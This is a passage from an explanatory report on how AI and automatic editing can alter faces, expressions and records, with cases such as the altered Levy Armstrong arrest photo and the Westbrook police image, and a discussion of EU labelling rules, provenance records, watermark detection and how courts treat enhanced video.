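It is less certain which software made the change. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that it was unclear how someone had altered the picture but that AI was likely. The Intercept tried to find out by checking for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google embeds in pictures made with its own AI tools. Google tells the public to check for it by asking its chatbot, Gemini. The table gives the results from The Intercept's article *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026).

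| Test, 22 January 2026 | Did the answer refer to SynthID? | Gemini's answer about the weeping picture |
|---|---|---|
| First, before publication | yes | all or part of it was likely made or modified with Google AI |
| Second, a few hours after publication | no | it was an authentic photograph |
| Third, less than an hour later | yes | it was not made with Google AI |

Google could not reproduce the first result. The Intercept gave Google the files but had not kept the exact wording of its question. People outside Google can't easily check for the watermark without Google's own tool, so they can't tell whether the first test gave a false positive or the third a false negative.

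The fault may lie in the chatbot that reports the result, not in the watermark. Gemini's second answer described Levy Armstrong as "stoic", which fits Noem's picture but not the one The Intercept had asked about. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found another fault in July. Its staff asked Gemini in four separate chats whether a real item and an AI-generated one had the watermark, varying the order. In every chat, Gemini gave the second item the same verdict as the first. That fault probably doesn't explain The Intercept's first result, because Gemini had then distinguished two copies of the weeping picture from Noem's original.

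SynthID has also helped to expose fakes, including a supposed arrest photograph of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. But even a reliable check would detect only Google's watermark, and a picture without it could come from another company's software. The earlier post had already shown that the weeping face was false. Someone with only the weeping version and Gemini's second answer would have thought it real.

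### What the weeping face did to opinions of her

Nobody appears to have measured this, but several lawyers have made predictions. Kushner said the White House was "prejudicing the potential jury pool". Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer not involved in the case, told The Intercept that the altered face made her look "weak and scared" and that some people might take this for guilt. Ron Kuby, another defence lawyer, expected the picture to have no serious legal consequences and thought the real problem was the prosecution.

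The experiments on defendants don't clearly support Lichtman's prediction. Tears made the actor in the capital-trial experiment look more remorseful, but did not change the sentence. In another experiment, remorse helped a defendant who denied the crime. Levy Armstrong has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors accuse her and the other defendants of intimidating the congregation. A frightened, crying woman might seem less likely to have threatened anyone, so the edit could even weaken the accusation. It could also make people think she had lost her composure because she knew she was in the wrong. Many viewers probably saw the caption about "church riots" first, and it would have influenced which interpretation they believed.

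Many people also learned quickly that the picture of Levy Armstrong crying was fake, because commenters on X said so and news outlets printed the two versions side by side. In the experiments with deepfakes of politicians, people thought worse of the politicians even when they found the videos hard to believe. Those videos, though, showed the politicians saying offensive things, and crying is not offensive. Some viewers may have thought worse of the White House than of Levy Armstrong.

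Kushner has since cited the picture in a court filing as evidence of the government's "nakedly obvious bad faith" and asked the court to ease the conditions of her release, according to The New Republic's *White House’s AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court*. He argued that the government's conduct since her arrest had already influenced the court's decision to place no restrictions on her co-defendants.

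Kushner's filing also alleges that the edit darkened her face. If so, this second change could have its own effect on viewers, since the experiment described earlier found that more prejudiced viewers saw anger sooner on Black faces. But that experiment compared computer-made faces of two races and did not test a darker version of one person's photograph.

By early November 2026 the case had grown to 38 defendants, all of whom had pleaded not guilty, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026). The court was hearing more than 60 motions, including one that accuses the government of selective or vindictive prosecution. No jury had heard the case, so the picture could not yet have affected a verdict. Even a conviction would not show that the picture had influenced jurors, because they would also have heard the evidence about the protest.

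### Phones that choose between faces

Many edits to faces are made for convenience. Best Take, a feature of Google's Pixel phones, merges faces from several group photographs taken close together (see the first section). Android Central's *How to use Best Take on a Google Pixel* explains that in the manual version, the owner chooses from the available expressions for each person and saves the result as a copy. The owner therefore knows which faces changed, but people who later receive the picture may not.

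The Pixel 10, released in 2025, has a feature called Auto Best Take that chooses a group photo for the owner. Thompson (2025) reports in *5 features for taking perfect group photos with Pixel 10* that the software analyses up to 150 frames to find one in which everyone looks right, and automatically creates a composite if there isn't one. According to Google's support pages, it needs only one tap of the shutter and a group of two or more faces.

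The owner does little to create these composites. According to Google's *Get a great photo every time with Top Shot*, Top Shot, which takes a burst of pictures and selects the best, has to be set to Auto. Someone who chooses that setting agrees once to all later composites, and may not remember months later that a particular picture could be one. It is unclear how often the compositing works. A reviewer at Android Authority tried for months and could not get it to work properly, and noted that until recently Google had not explained how to trigger it.

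The same phones can alter faces in other ways. With Zoom Enhance, the owner crops a photograph, asks the software to add detail, can compare the result with the original, and then saves a copy. Auto Unblur removes blur without any action by the owner, according to BGR's *5 Hidden Google Pixel Features That Can Make Your Photos Even Better*. Blur can show that someone was turning or flinching when the shutter opened, and sharpening the face might make the person look calm and deliberate.

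Suppose a colleague photographed a shop's staff an hour after cash disappeared, and the phone combined a burst of frames into one picture, using the frame with a worker's broadest smile for her face. The manager might think she looked strangely cheerful, when she had only smiled for an instant at the photographer's joke. The date, place and people would all be right. Todorov and Porter found that first impressions differ as much between pictures of one person as between people, which suggests that the choice of frame could matter. But nobody appears to have tested whether composites like this change what viewers think someone felt or meant.

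### Corrected eyes and softened voices

Callers usually switch on gaze correction themselves, using software such as Nvidia's Broadcast. The software alters the picture before it leaves the caller's computer, so the person at the other end sees only the corrected eyes, and any recording made there will not contain the real gaze. If the manager had questioned the worker over video while reading from a list of accusations, he could seem in the recording to be looking at her throughout. The gaze experiments described earlier suggest that this might make him look more attentive and competent than he was, at least if he had been looking well below the camera.

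Edits can also change voices. In 2024 the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank announced that it was developing software to make angry callers sound calmer to call-centre staff without changing their words. Staff would know about the software, since its purpose is to protect them from abuse, but callers might not.

The version of the call that the company keeps can affect how people later judge it. A supervisor who heard only the softened version might conclude that the operator had hung up on a polite customer. A supervisor who heard only the original might wonder why the operator had not tried to calm a furious customer, without realising that the operator had heard a milder voice. The company would need to keep both versions to judge the operator or the customer fairly. The experiments described earlier did not test this, since their participants judged altered faces more often than altered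 voices.

### YouTube's unrequested changes

In June 2025, viewers began to notice that some YouTube Shorts, the platform's short vertical videos, looked as if AI had edited them, with faces and hair that seemed too clean to be real. Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025) reports that complaints grew in August, when the musician Rhett Shull published a video about altered clips from several channels, including Shull's own. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* reports that another musician, Rick Beato, had noticed that part of an interview with the Pearl Jam guitarist Mike McCready looked odd, as if it had been filtered.

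YouTube confirmed that it was experimenting on some Shorts. Its creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, said the company used "traditional machine learning technology" to "unblur, denoise, and improve clarity in videos", and a spokesperson said this was not generative AI. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, replied that machine learning is part of AI and accused the company of choosing the term to hide this. YouTube had not asked the creators for consent, and Android Authority reported that creators could not switch the processing off. Koskie (2025), in *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, adds that viewers did not know either.

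The name of the technique matters less than whether the software altered details that viewers use to judge a face. Removing noise tends to smooth skin, which could erase the fine creases beside the eyes. Many people treat those creases as the sign of a real smile, so without them a smile might look merely polite. Sharpening could instead deepen the lines of a frown. These are possibilities, since no one has reported that YouTube's processing changed how any particular person seemed to feel.

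Creators described a different harm. Shull argued that artificial-looking videos make viewers question what they are seeing, which erodes their trust. This is plausible, since viewers in Wegmann and colleagues' experiments found a lecture less credible after the researchers degraded the real footage. But nobody has published a comparison of viewers' trust in the processed Shorts and the originals.

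YouTube has since given people more control while making automatic processing a permanent feature. In YouTube's *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens*, the company announced that AI would upscale videos uploaded below 1080p, a common high-definition standard. It promised to keep the original files, let creators opt out and label the upscaled version in the player's settings. YouTube's *Video & audio quality enhancements*, a help page, describes the current rules:

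- YouTube may sharpen pictures, adjust colour and brightness, and alter sound automatically, though it does not do so for every video.
- Creators can turn off visual or audio enhancement for their channel, but only for future uploads.
- Viewers can switch from the upscaled picture to the resolution of the upload.

This protects viewers who know to check the settings. A police officer or journalist who takes a screenshot of a fight video on YouTube may not check them, and may capture an upscaled face. The software has to predict the most detail in small or distant faces, where viewers are also least likely to notice a wrong mouth. If the uploader still has the file on a phone, that copy is the better record.

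### A police photograph with the wrong words

In late June 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, posted a photograph on Facebook of drugs and equipment they had seized from a home. An officer had asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge. ChatGPT added the badge but also changed the lettering on the packages and obscured or removed some items, according to Womack, in *Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media*.

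Hundreds of people commented, many pointing out the malformed text. On Tuesday morning, two days after posting the picture, the department denied that AI had generated it. It wrote that the packaging was "most likely foreign" and that perhaps the drug dealers had used AI to design it. Then the officer showed the original to Captain Steven Goldberg, and they noticed the differences. By early afternoon the department had replaced its posts with the unaltered photograph, which showed English text on the packages.

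The Miami Herald's *Police apologize after using AI-altered photo to boast about Maine drug bust* reports that the department blamed "a Photoshop app" in its apology, and police later said the app was ChatGPT. Goldberg said no one in the department had known the chatbot could make such changes. The department has stopped using AI for its social media posts.

Image tools like this one often generate a whole new picture using the old one as a guide, so a request to change one corner can alter the rest. The officer wanted to add a badge and had no reason to compare every package with the original. People also add a logo to a picture, straighten it or brighten it before putting it in a report.

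Commenters caught the Westbrook edit mainly because misspelled words are easy to recognise as wrong. But if the manager asked a chatbot to add the shop's logo to a still of the worker, it might also slightly change the worker's mouth or direction of gaze, and neither change would look like a mistake. Gupta and colleagues' participants had trouble finding small changes of this kind even though they knew that half the pictures were fake.

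The department's denial concerned objects that its own officers had seized. Department leaders assumed the gibberish was real because drug packaging often has odd text on it, and they defended the picture publicly without checking the original. The case resembles the experiment in which people signed a false statement after watching doctored footage of a partner cheating, but there is no evidence that the altered picture changed any officer's memory. The leaders may never have looked closely at the packages.

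The altered photograph was a publicity image of objects, so it showed no facial expression from which to judge anyone's intent. Some commenters said the department had "gaslit" them, and one accused it of lying, but they were reacting more to the denial than to the edit. Police charged six people after the search, and the picture could have mattered to them if someone had used it to show how many packages were on the counter.

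### Compression that fills in what it removed

Software can also change a record just by storing or sending it. Ordinary compression formats such as JPEG discard fine detail and leave blur or blocky patches, which most viewers recognise as poor quality. In neural compression, the software stores a short code and a neural network generates a picture from it. The picture can look sharp even though the network has filled in detail that the code left out. A raised lip corner might disappear, or a neutral mouth might gain a faint smile, without any blur to show that detail was lost.

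Conventional software has made this type of error in documents. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox office scanners were changing digits in scanned pages. To save space, the compression software reused a small patch of the image wherever it found a similar one, so it sometimes replaced a 6 with an 8. The pages looked clean even though some of the numbers were wrong. Xerox later issued a fix.

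People can check a number in a scanned invoice against the paper version, but it is harder to agree that a facial expression is wrong, because viewers disagree about real faces too. The experiments on faces described earlier did not compare neural compression with ordinary compression, so there is no measurement of how often neural compression changes the emotion viewers perceive or their judgments of guilt.

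In the Levy Armstrong and Westbrook cases, an earlier picture showed what the edit had changed. If a security camera used neural compression before saving its footage, no earlier picture would exist.

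## Rules, labels and technical records of editing

There might be no earlier version of the shop worker's clip to expose the edit, as there was in the Levy Armstrong and Westbrook cases. She would then depend on a law that requires software to mark its edits, a technical record attached to the file, or a court that asks where the clip came from. All three work better on large fabrications than on a slightly raised smile or a turned glance in an otherwise genuine recording.

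### What the EU now requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that put AI tools on the market (providers) and for the businesses, public bodies and professionals that use them (deployers). Providers must mark their tools' output in a machine-readable form so that people can find out that AI generated or manipulated it. Deployers must tell viewers if the result is a deepfake. Viewers must be able to see or hear this notice without special software, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough.

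These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Providers with tools already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that this extension came from a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

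The Act does not cover people who use AI for personal purposes, even if they make a deepfake and post it on social media. If a colleague with a grudge edited the shop's clip at home, he would not have to label it, though the company that provides his editing tool might still have to mark the output. If the manager edited it for a disciplinary hearing, the shop would be the deployer. Police don't have to mark or label edits that a law authorises for investigating crime, but they must still follow the ordinary rules on disclosing evidence.

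### Would a slightly raised smile need a mark?

The Act's marking duty does not apply where a tool only assists with standard editing, or where it makes no substantial change to the user's material "or the semantics thereof" (its meaning), according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) published guidelines with examples, some of which the table lists.

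| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| noise reduction, sharpening, compression | replacing a face, or "substantial facial modification" |
| minor changes to playback speed | changing someone's body shape or skin colour |
| blurring faces, removing red-eye | adding or removing people or objects so that the meaning changes |
| filling in pixels for clarity | composites that change how people or events appear |

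Neither list mentions a smile or a glance. The argument for exempting the worker's smile depends on the word "substantial". If only substantial changes to a face need a mark, smaller ones presumably don't, and this edit moved the corners of her mouth by a few pixels without replacing her face. The guidelines also exempt minor edits for cosmetic purposes, and portrait retouching often involves changes of this size.

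The argument for marking such an edit is that it can change meaning. According to the Commission, editing is no longer standard when a material change affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". Adding a smile during questions about missing cash could change what viewers think the worker meant, even if few pixels moved. The Commission also says that standard editing does not generate new content, whereas a neural network that repaints the mouth does. This second point is weaker for older warping software, which only moves existing pixels.

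The argument for marking is stronger when people will use a recording to judge someone. The same smile in a holiday portrait would probably be exempt, since the Commission wants each case assessed separately. But the company that made the tool must do the marking, and it usually can't know whether a customer is retouching a portrait or a disciplinary interview. If it marked only smiles above a certain strength, it would miss the edit to the shop's clip. Marking every changed expression would catch that edit, but many harmless pictures would be marked too.

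The deployer's duty to label raises a similar doubt, because the Act's definition of a deepfake is wider than the everyday one. It covers AI-manipulated content that resembles real people or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful, whether or not the deployer meant to deceive. The Commission says that authenticity includes how real people actually behaved, but also that cosmetic adjustments may be too minor to matter. It says, for example, that a radio broadcast with adjusted sound is not a deepfake if the speakers' words and way of speaking stay the same. By analogy, a clip that changes how the worker looked while she answered should carry a label.

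Under the guidelines, a phone composite of faces from different moments seems to need a mark if it changes how the picture represents people. Live gaze correction can go unmarked only if nobody records the call, the people on it know about the correction, and marking isn't technically feasible. Noise reduction and sharpening are exempt, although either could alter the fine lines that viewers use to read a face.

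### How a provenance record works

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that states where it came from and how it was edited. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Adobe and Microsoft led the initiative, and Google, Meta and OpenAI announced related efforts in 2024, according to Information Age's *Big tech rallies around AI labelling standard*. If the shop's camera supported C2PA, the process would go roughly like this:

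1. The camera's software calculates a hash of the clip, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the clip changes.
2. The software writes a record that contains the hash, the device, the time and the action, in this case recording a video.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate shows whose key it is, and anyone can check the signature without knowing the key.
4. Someone edits the clip in software that supports the standard. This software hashes the new version, lists the changes, attaches the camera's record as history and adds its own signature.
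5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signatures. If the hash doesn't match, someone has changed the file since the last signature.

This would detect an edit that raised a smile if the editor used software that supports the record and left the record in place. The history would show that an edited version existed, and the first hash would identify the original in the shop's archive.

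The signed record of a file's history is more accurately called tamper-evident than tamperproof, the term used by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. A change to the signed file is detectable, but anyone can remove the whole record by saving the clip in software that ignores it. A screenshot is a new file without the old history, and older cameras never make a record. As long as most genuine files have no record, a missing record is weak evidence of editing.

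A valid signature also authenticates only the file. Someone could play the edited clip on a good screen and film it with a signing camera, and the new recording would have a valid signature even though the smile in it was false.

### How a pixel watermark works

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive steps that delete a provenance record. In a simple version, software assigns each pixel +1 or −1 according to a secret random pattern, then brightens the +1 pixels and darkens the −1 pixels by a small amount, a. To find the mark, a detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the result by the pixel's +1 or −1, and averages the products. This average is close to a in a marked picture and close to zero in an unmarked one, where the positive and negative products nearly cancel.

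Chance variation in that average is about s/√n, where s is the spread of pixel brightness and n the number of pixels. The mark therefore stands out from chance by

z = a√n / s

standard deviations. The table assumes that s is 50 and a is 1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and that heavy recompression leaves a fifth of the mark.

| Part of one picture that carries the mark | Pixels | z, fresh mark | z, after recompression |
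|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 1,000,000 | 20 | 4 |
| Cropped face | 40,000 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Mouth only | 800 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

An unmarked picture reaches a z of 4 by chance about once in 30,000 times, but a z of 0.8 about one time in five. So this watermark survives recompression or cropping to the face, but not both. A mark on the mouth alone would be undetectable in a photograph. Video gives the detector more pixels, so a false smile lasting all 1,200 frames of the shop's clip would be easy to detect, with a z of about 20. A half-second smile would cover only 15 frames, for a z of 2.2, or 0.4 after recompression.

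Tools can avoid this problem by marking the whole frame. But the mark then shows only that an AI tool processed the picture, and it would be the same if the tool had brightened only the wall behind the worker.

Screenshots often resize the picture, so its pixels no longer line up with the pattern, and the average falls towards zero unless the detector can work out the new size and position. Commercial systems generally use neural networks to add and find marks that tolerate some resizing.

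| What happens to the clip | Provenance record | Pixel watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone saves it in software that supports C2PA | stays and gains an entry | usually survives |
| Someone saves it in other software | disappears or stops matching | usually survives, but weaker after heavy compression |
| Someone takes a screenshot | disappears | may survive |
| Someone films the screen | disappears | less likely to survive |
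| The camera or editing tool lacks the feature | never existed | never existed |

Watermarks can also make a genuine expression look fake. If an AI tool makes a harmless change to a genuine clip and watermarks it, a manager who really did sneer could point to the watermark as evidence that software changed his face.

### What the code of practice adds

Independent experts drafted a code of practice to help companies comply with Article 50. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. The code, which the European Commission (2026) published in June, commits providers of image and video tools to using both signed metadata and a watermark in most cases. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, thinks C2PA is the only technology that meets the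 code's description of signed metadata.

Together, the metadata and the watermark should survive recompression, screenshots and filming from a screen, as far as is technically feasible. Providers must also offer a detector, normally free of charge, that shows whether a result comes from the metadata, the watermark or something else. Such a detector would have helped The Intercept's reporters, who got three conflicting answers about the weeping photograph. Fact-checkers have to try each provider's detector in turn until providers connect their systems, which they must do by 2 February 2027.

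The code has weaker rules on disclosing exactly what changed. It encourages but does not require providers to record the type of edit, such as removing an object, and it recommends combining several edits into one entry. Deployers who label a deepfake must show an icon with the letters "AI", and may add that the software altered a face. Viewers of the shop's clip most need that optional detail, though the experiments on warnings suggest that even people who believe a specific warning may go on relying on the video.

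Detecting unmarked edits is also optional, because the code's drafters judged the methods too immature. The system would therefore miss an edit made with a tool that adds no marks.

### How courts decide whether to accept a video

In US federal courts, a party who offers a video must produce enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what the party claims. Usually a witness who was present testifies that the video fairly shows what happened. If nobody was present, someone who knows the camera system can explain how it records and stores footage. State courts generally have similar rules.

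An edit that raised the worker's smile could pass either test. The manager could honestly testify that the clip shows the interview, because the room and the words are right, and watching the edited version might have changed his memory of the worker's face. A technician could describe the camera accurately without knowing what happened to the file after someone copied it. If the technician had calculated a hash when copying the file, the hash would reveal any later change but not an earlier one.

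In *State v. Puloka*, a Washington State court considered an edit that the defence had disclosed. Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder after a shooting at a bar in 2021. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, he argued that he had tried to calm the situation, had fired in self-defence and had unintentionally killed his opponent and two bystanders. His intent was therefore central to the case.

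A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on a phone. The unaltered video was already in evidence, but the defence also wanted to show an enhanced version. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that the defence's expert thought the original's resolution was too low and that it had motion blur and blocky edges. He used Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro to enhance it, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*.

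On 29 March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough refused to admit the AI-enhanced version of the video. The court applied the Frye test, which requires a scientific method to be generally accepted by the relevant experts. Film-makers widely use Topaz software, but the judge decided that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it (Duane Morris, *Artificial . . . evidence?*). He also feared "a muddling of eyewitness testimony" and a "trial within a trial" about how the AI worked (SiliconANGLE, *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible*, 2024).

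The worry about eyewitnesses fits the experiments on edited pictures and memory. But the judge could examine the method only because the defence had disclosed it, and could also compare the result with the original. If someone secretly edited a recording to strengthen a smile, no one would have a reason to ask for such a hearing. The decision also comes from one trial court and does not bind others. In the EU, a similar enhancement might count as standard editing, since the guidelines exempt filling in pixels for clarity. That exemption concerns only whether the tool must mark its output, and a European court could still reject the footage.

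Two proposed US federal rules deal with AI evidence more directly, but neither is in force. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for public comment, and the comment period closed in February 2026. The rule would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony. Under the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027. It might cover an openly enhanced video offered without an expert, but it would do little about a covert edit, because the party would offer the clip as an ordinary recording.

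The other draft would add to Rule 901 a procedure for claims that AI fabricated all or part of an item of evidence. The party making the claim would first have to produce enough evidence to support it. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a stricter test than the ordinary one. In 2025 the rules committee decided to hold this draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment.

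Under that draft, the shop worker could testify that she hadn't smiled, but a judge might not consider that enough. The original clip or a log of the edit would make her case easily. Without either, she would probably need detection software, which often misses small changes to a face.

### When people accept an altered expression

Laws and standards leave software designers many choices, and one study gives some idea of what people find acceptable. For *The shallow of your smile*, Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier (2021) recruited 303 people in France, mostly students. Each read 12 short stories about an imaginary device that changes the emotion in a voice as people speak or listen, and rated how morally acceptable each use was on a scale with a midpoint of 5.

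| Situation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Everyone involved knows the device's purpose | 6.49 |
| The user hides its purpose from other people | 6.08 |
| Someone hides its purpose from the user | 3.3 |

Participants rejected deceiving the user even though they had read that the device would work better if its purpose was hidden. It made no difference whether they imagined themselves or a stranger as the user. When everyone knew the purpose, participants preferred uses that treated a problem (6.7) to those that enhanced a normal ability (6.2). They found reducing anxiety (6.8) or anger (6.5) more acceptable than adding a smile (6.3).

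The shop worker's position is closest to the one that participants rejected, because software changes her expression without her knowledge. Her position is arguably worse, since the people in the stories at least knew they had a device. Participants' tolerance for deceiving listeners is weaker evidence of how they would judge edited records. They imagined situations such as conversations and therapy, and nobody asked them about a recording that an employer would use to decide whether someone was a thief.

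The sample was young and educated, and the paper lists a voice technology company, Alta Voce, among its authors' affiliations. Tools that alter voices and faces have also become much more common since 2021, which may have changed people's views.

### Designing software that handles records

The most useful design choice is to keep the original. Software can save each edit as a new file, leave the original unchanged and store the original's hash somewhere else. A camera system that enhances footage or uses neural compression before saving it would also need to keep a conventional copy.

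A log of changes should be specific, because "AI-modified" could mean either a brighter wall or a raised smile. An entry that gives the tool, time, request and edited area of the picture would let a tribunal see at once that someone had changed a worker's mouth.

Software can also leave faces untouched unless the user asks for a change. When an image generator redraws a whole picture, a program can copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the requested area:

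final = m × new + (1 − m) × original

Here m is 1 inside the requested area, 0 elsewhere, and in between along the edge to hide the join. If the Westbrook officer's tool had worked this way, adding the badge could not have changed the packages. For a request that affects the whole picture, such as "make this sharper", the software could set m to 0 on faces and ask the user before changing them.

Viewing software could play the edited version beside the original, in sync, with the changed areas highlighted. This should help, but probably not completely, just as showing footage at both speeds only reduced the slow-motion bias. It would also be sensible to write down the manager's account of the interview before showing him either version.

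These measures mainly prevent accidental and automatic changes, and they give an honest owner a way to prove what the camera recorded. They don't stop a dishonest person from using other software.

### Cost, privacy and ordinary retouching

The cost of storing original footage depends on how much of it the software alters. A camera that records at 4 megabits per second produces about 43 gigabytes a day, so keeping a second copy of everything for 30 days takes about 1.3 terabytes. Keeping the original of one 40-second clip takes 20 megabytes. Cost is therefore a reasonable objection to keeping originals when a system enhances all its footage, but a poor one when software edits only on request.

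Privacy is a more serious problem, because a record that names the person who filmed an abusive official could endanger them. In comments on a draft of the EU code, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, said such records should contain only personal data that is strictly necessary or that the user chooses to include. It also wanted companies to be able to remove personal information on request, or when it is no longer needed in the record, while keeping the rest of the editing history. This would suit the shop's clip, because knowing that the mouth was edited matters more to a viewer than knowing who owned the camera. The shop could keep the editor's name in its own files in case a tribunal needed it.

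Keeping originals raises the same problem, because someone may have blurred a bystander's face for good reason and an unblurred copy partly defeats the purpose. Restricting access and setting a deletion date would help, but if the shop deleted the original before the hearing, the worker would lose her best evidence.

Many changes to faces are harmless or welcome. People retouch portraits, and Guerouaou and colleagues point out that patients who rely on voice technology might want to sound happier than the device allows. If software warned viewers about every change, they might soon ignore the warnings. A rule against editing faces would also make no sense in a portrait app. Strict defaults would be better suited to security cameras, police cameras and recorded interviews.

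An ordinary picture can later become a record, such as a group photograph taken on the day some cash disappeared. For phones, the simplest solution is to keep the frames that went into a composite and note which frame each face came from. The owner could still share the picture in which everyone smiles, and anyone who later needed to know how a worker looked at that moment could check the original frames.
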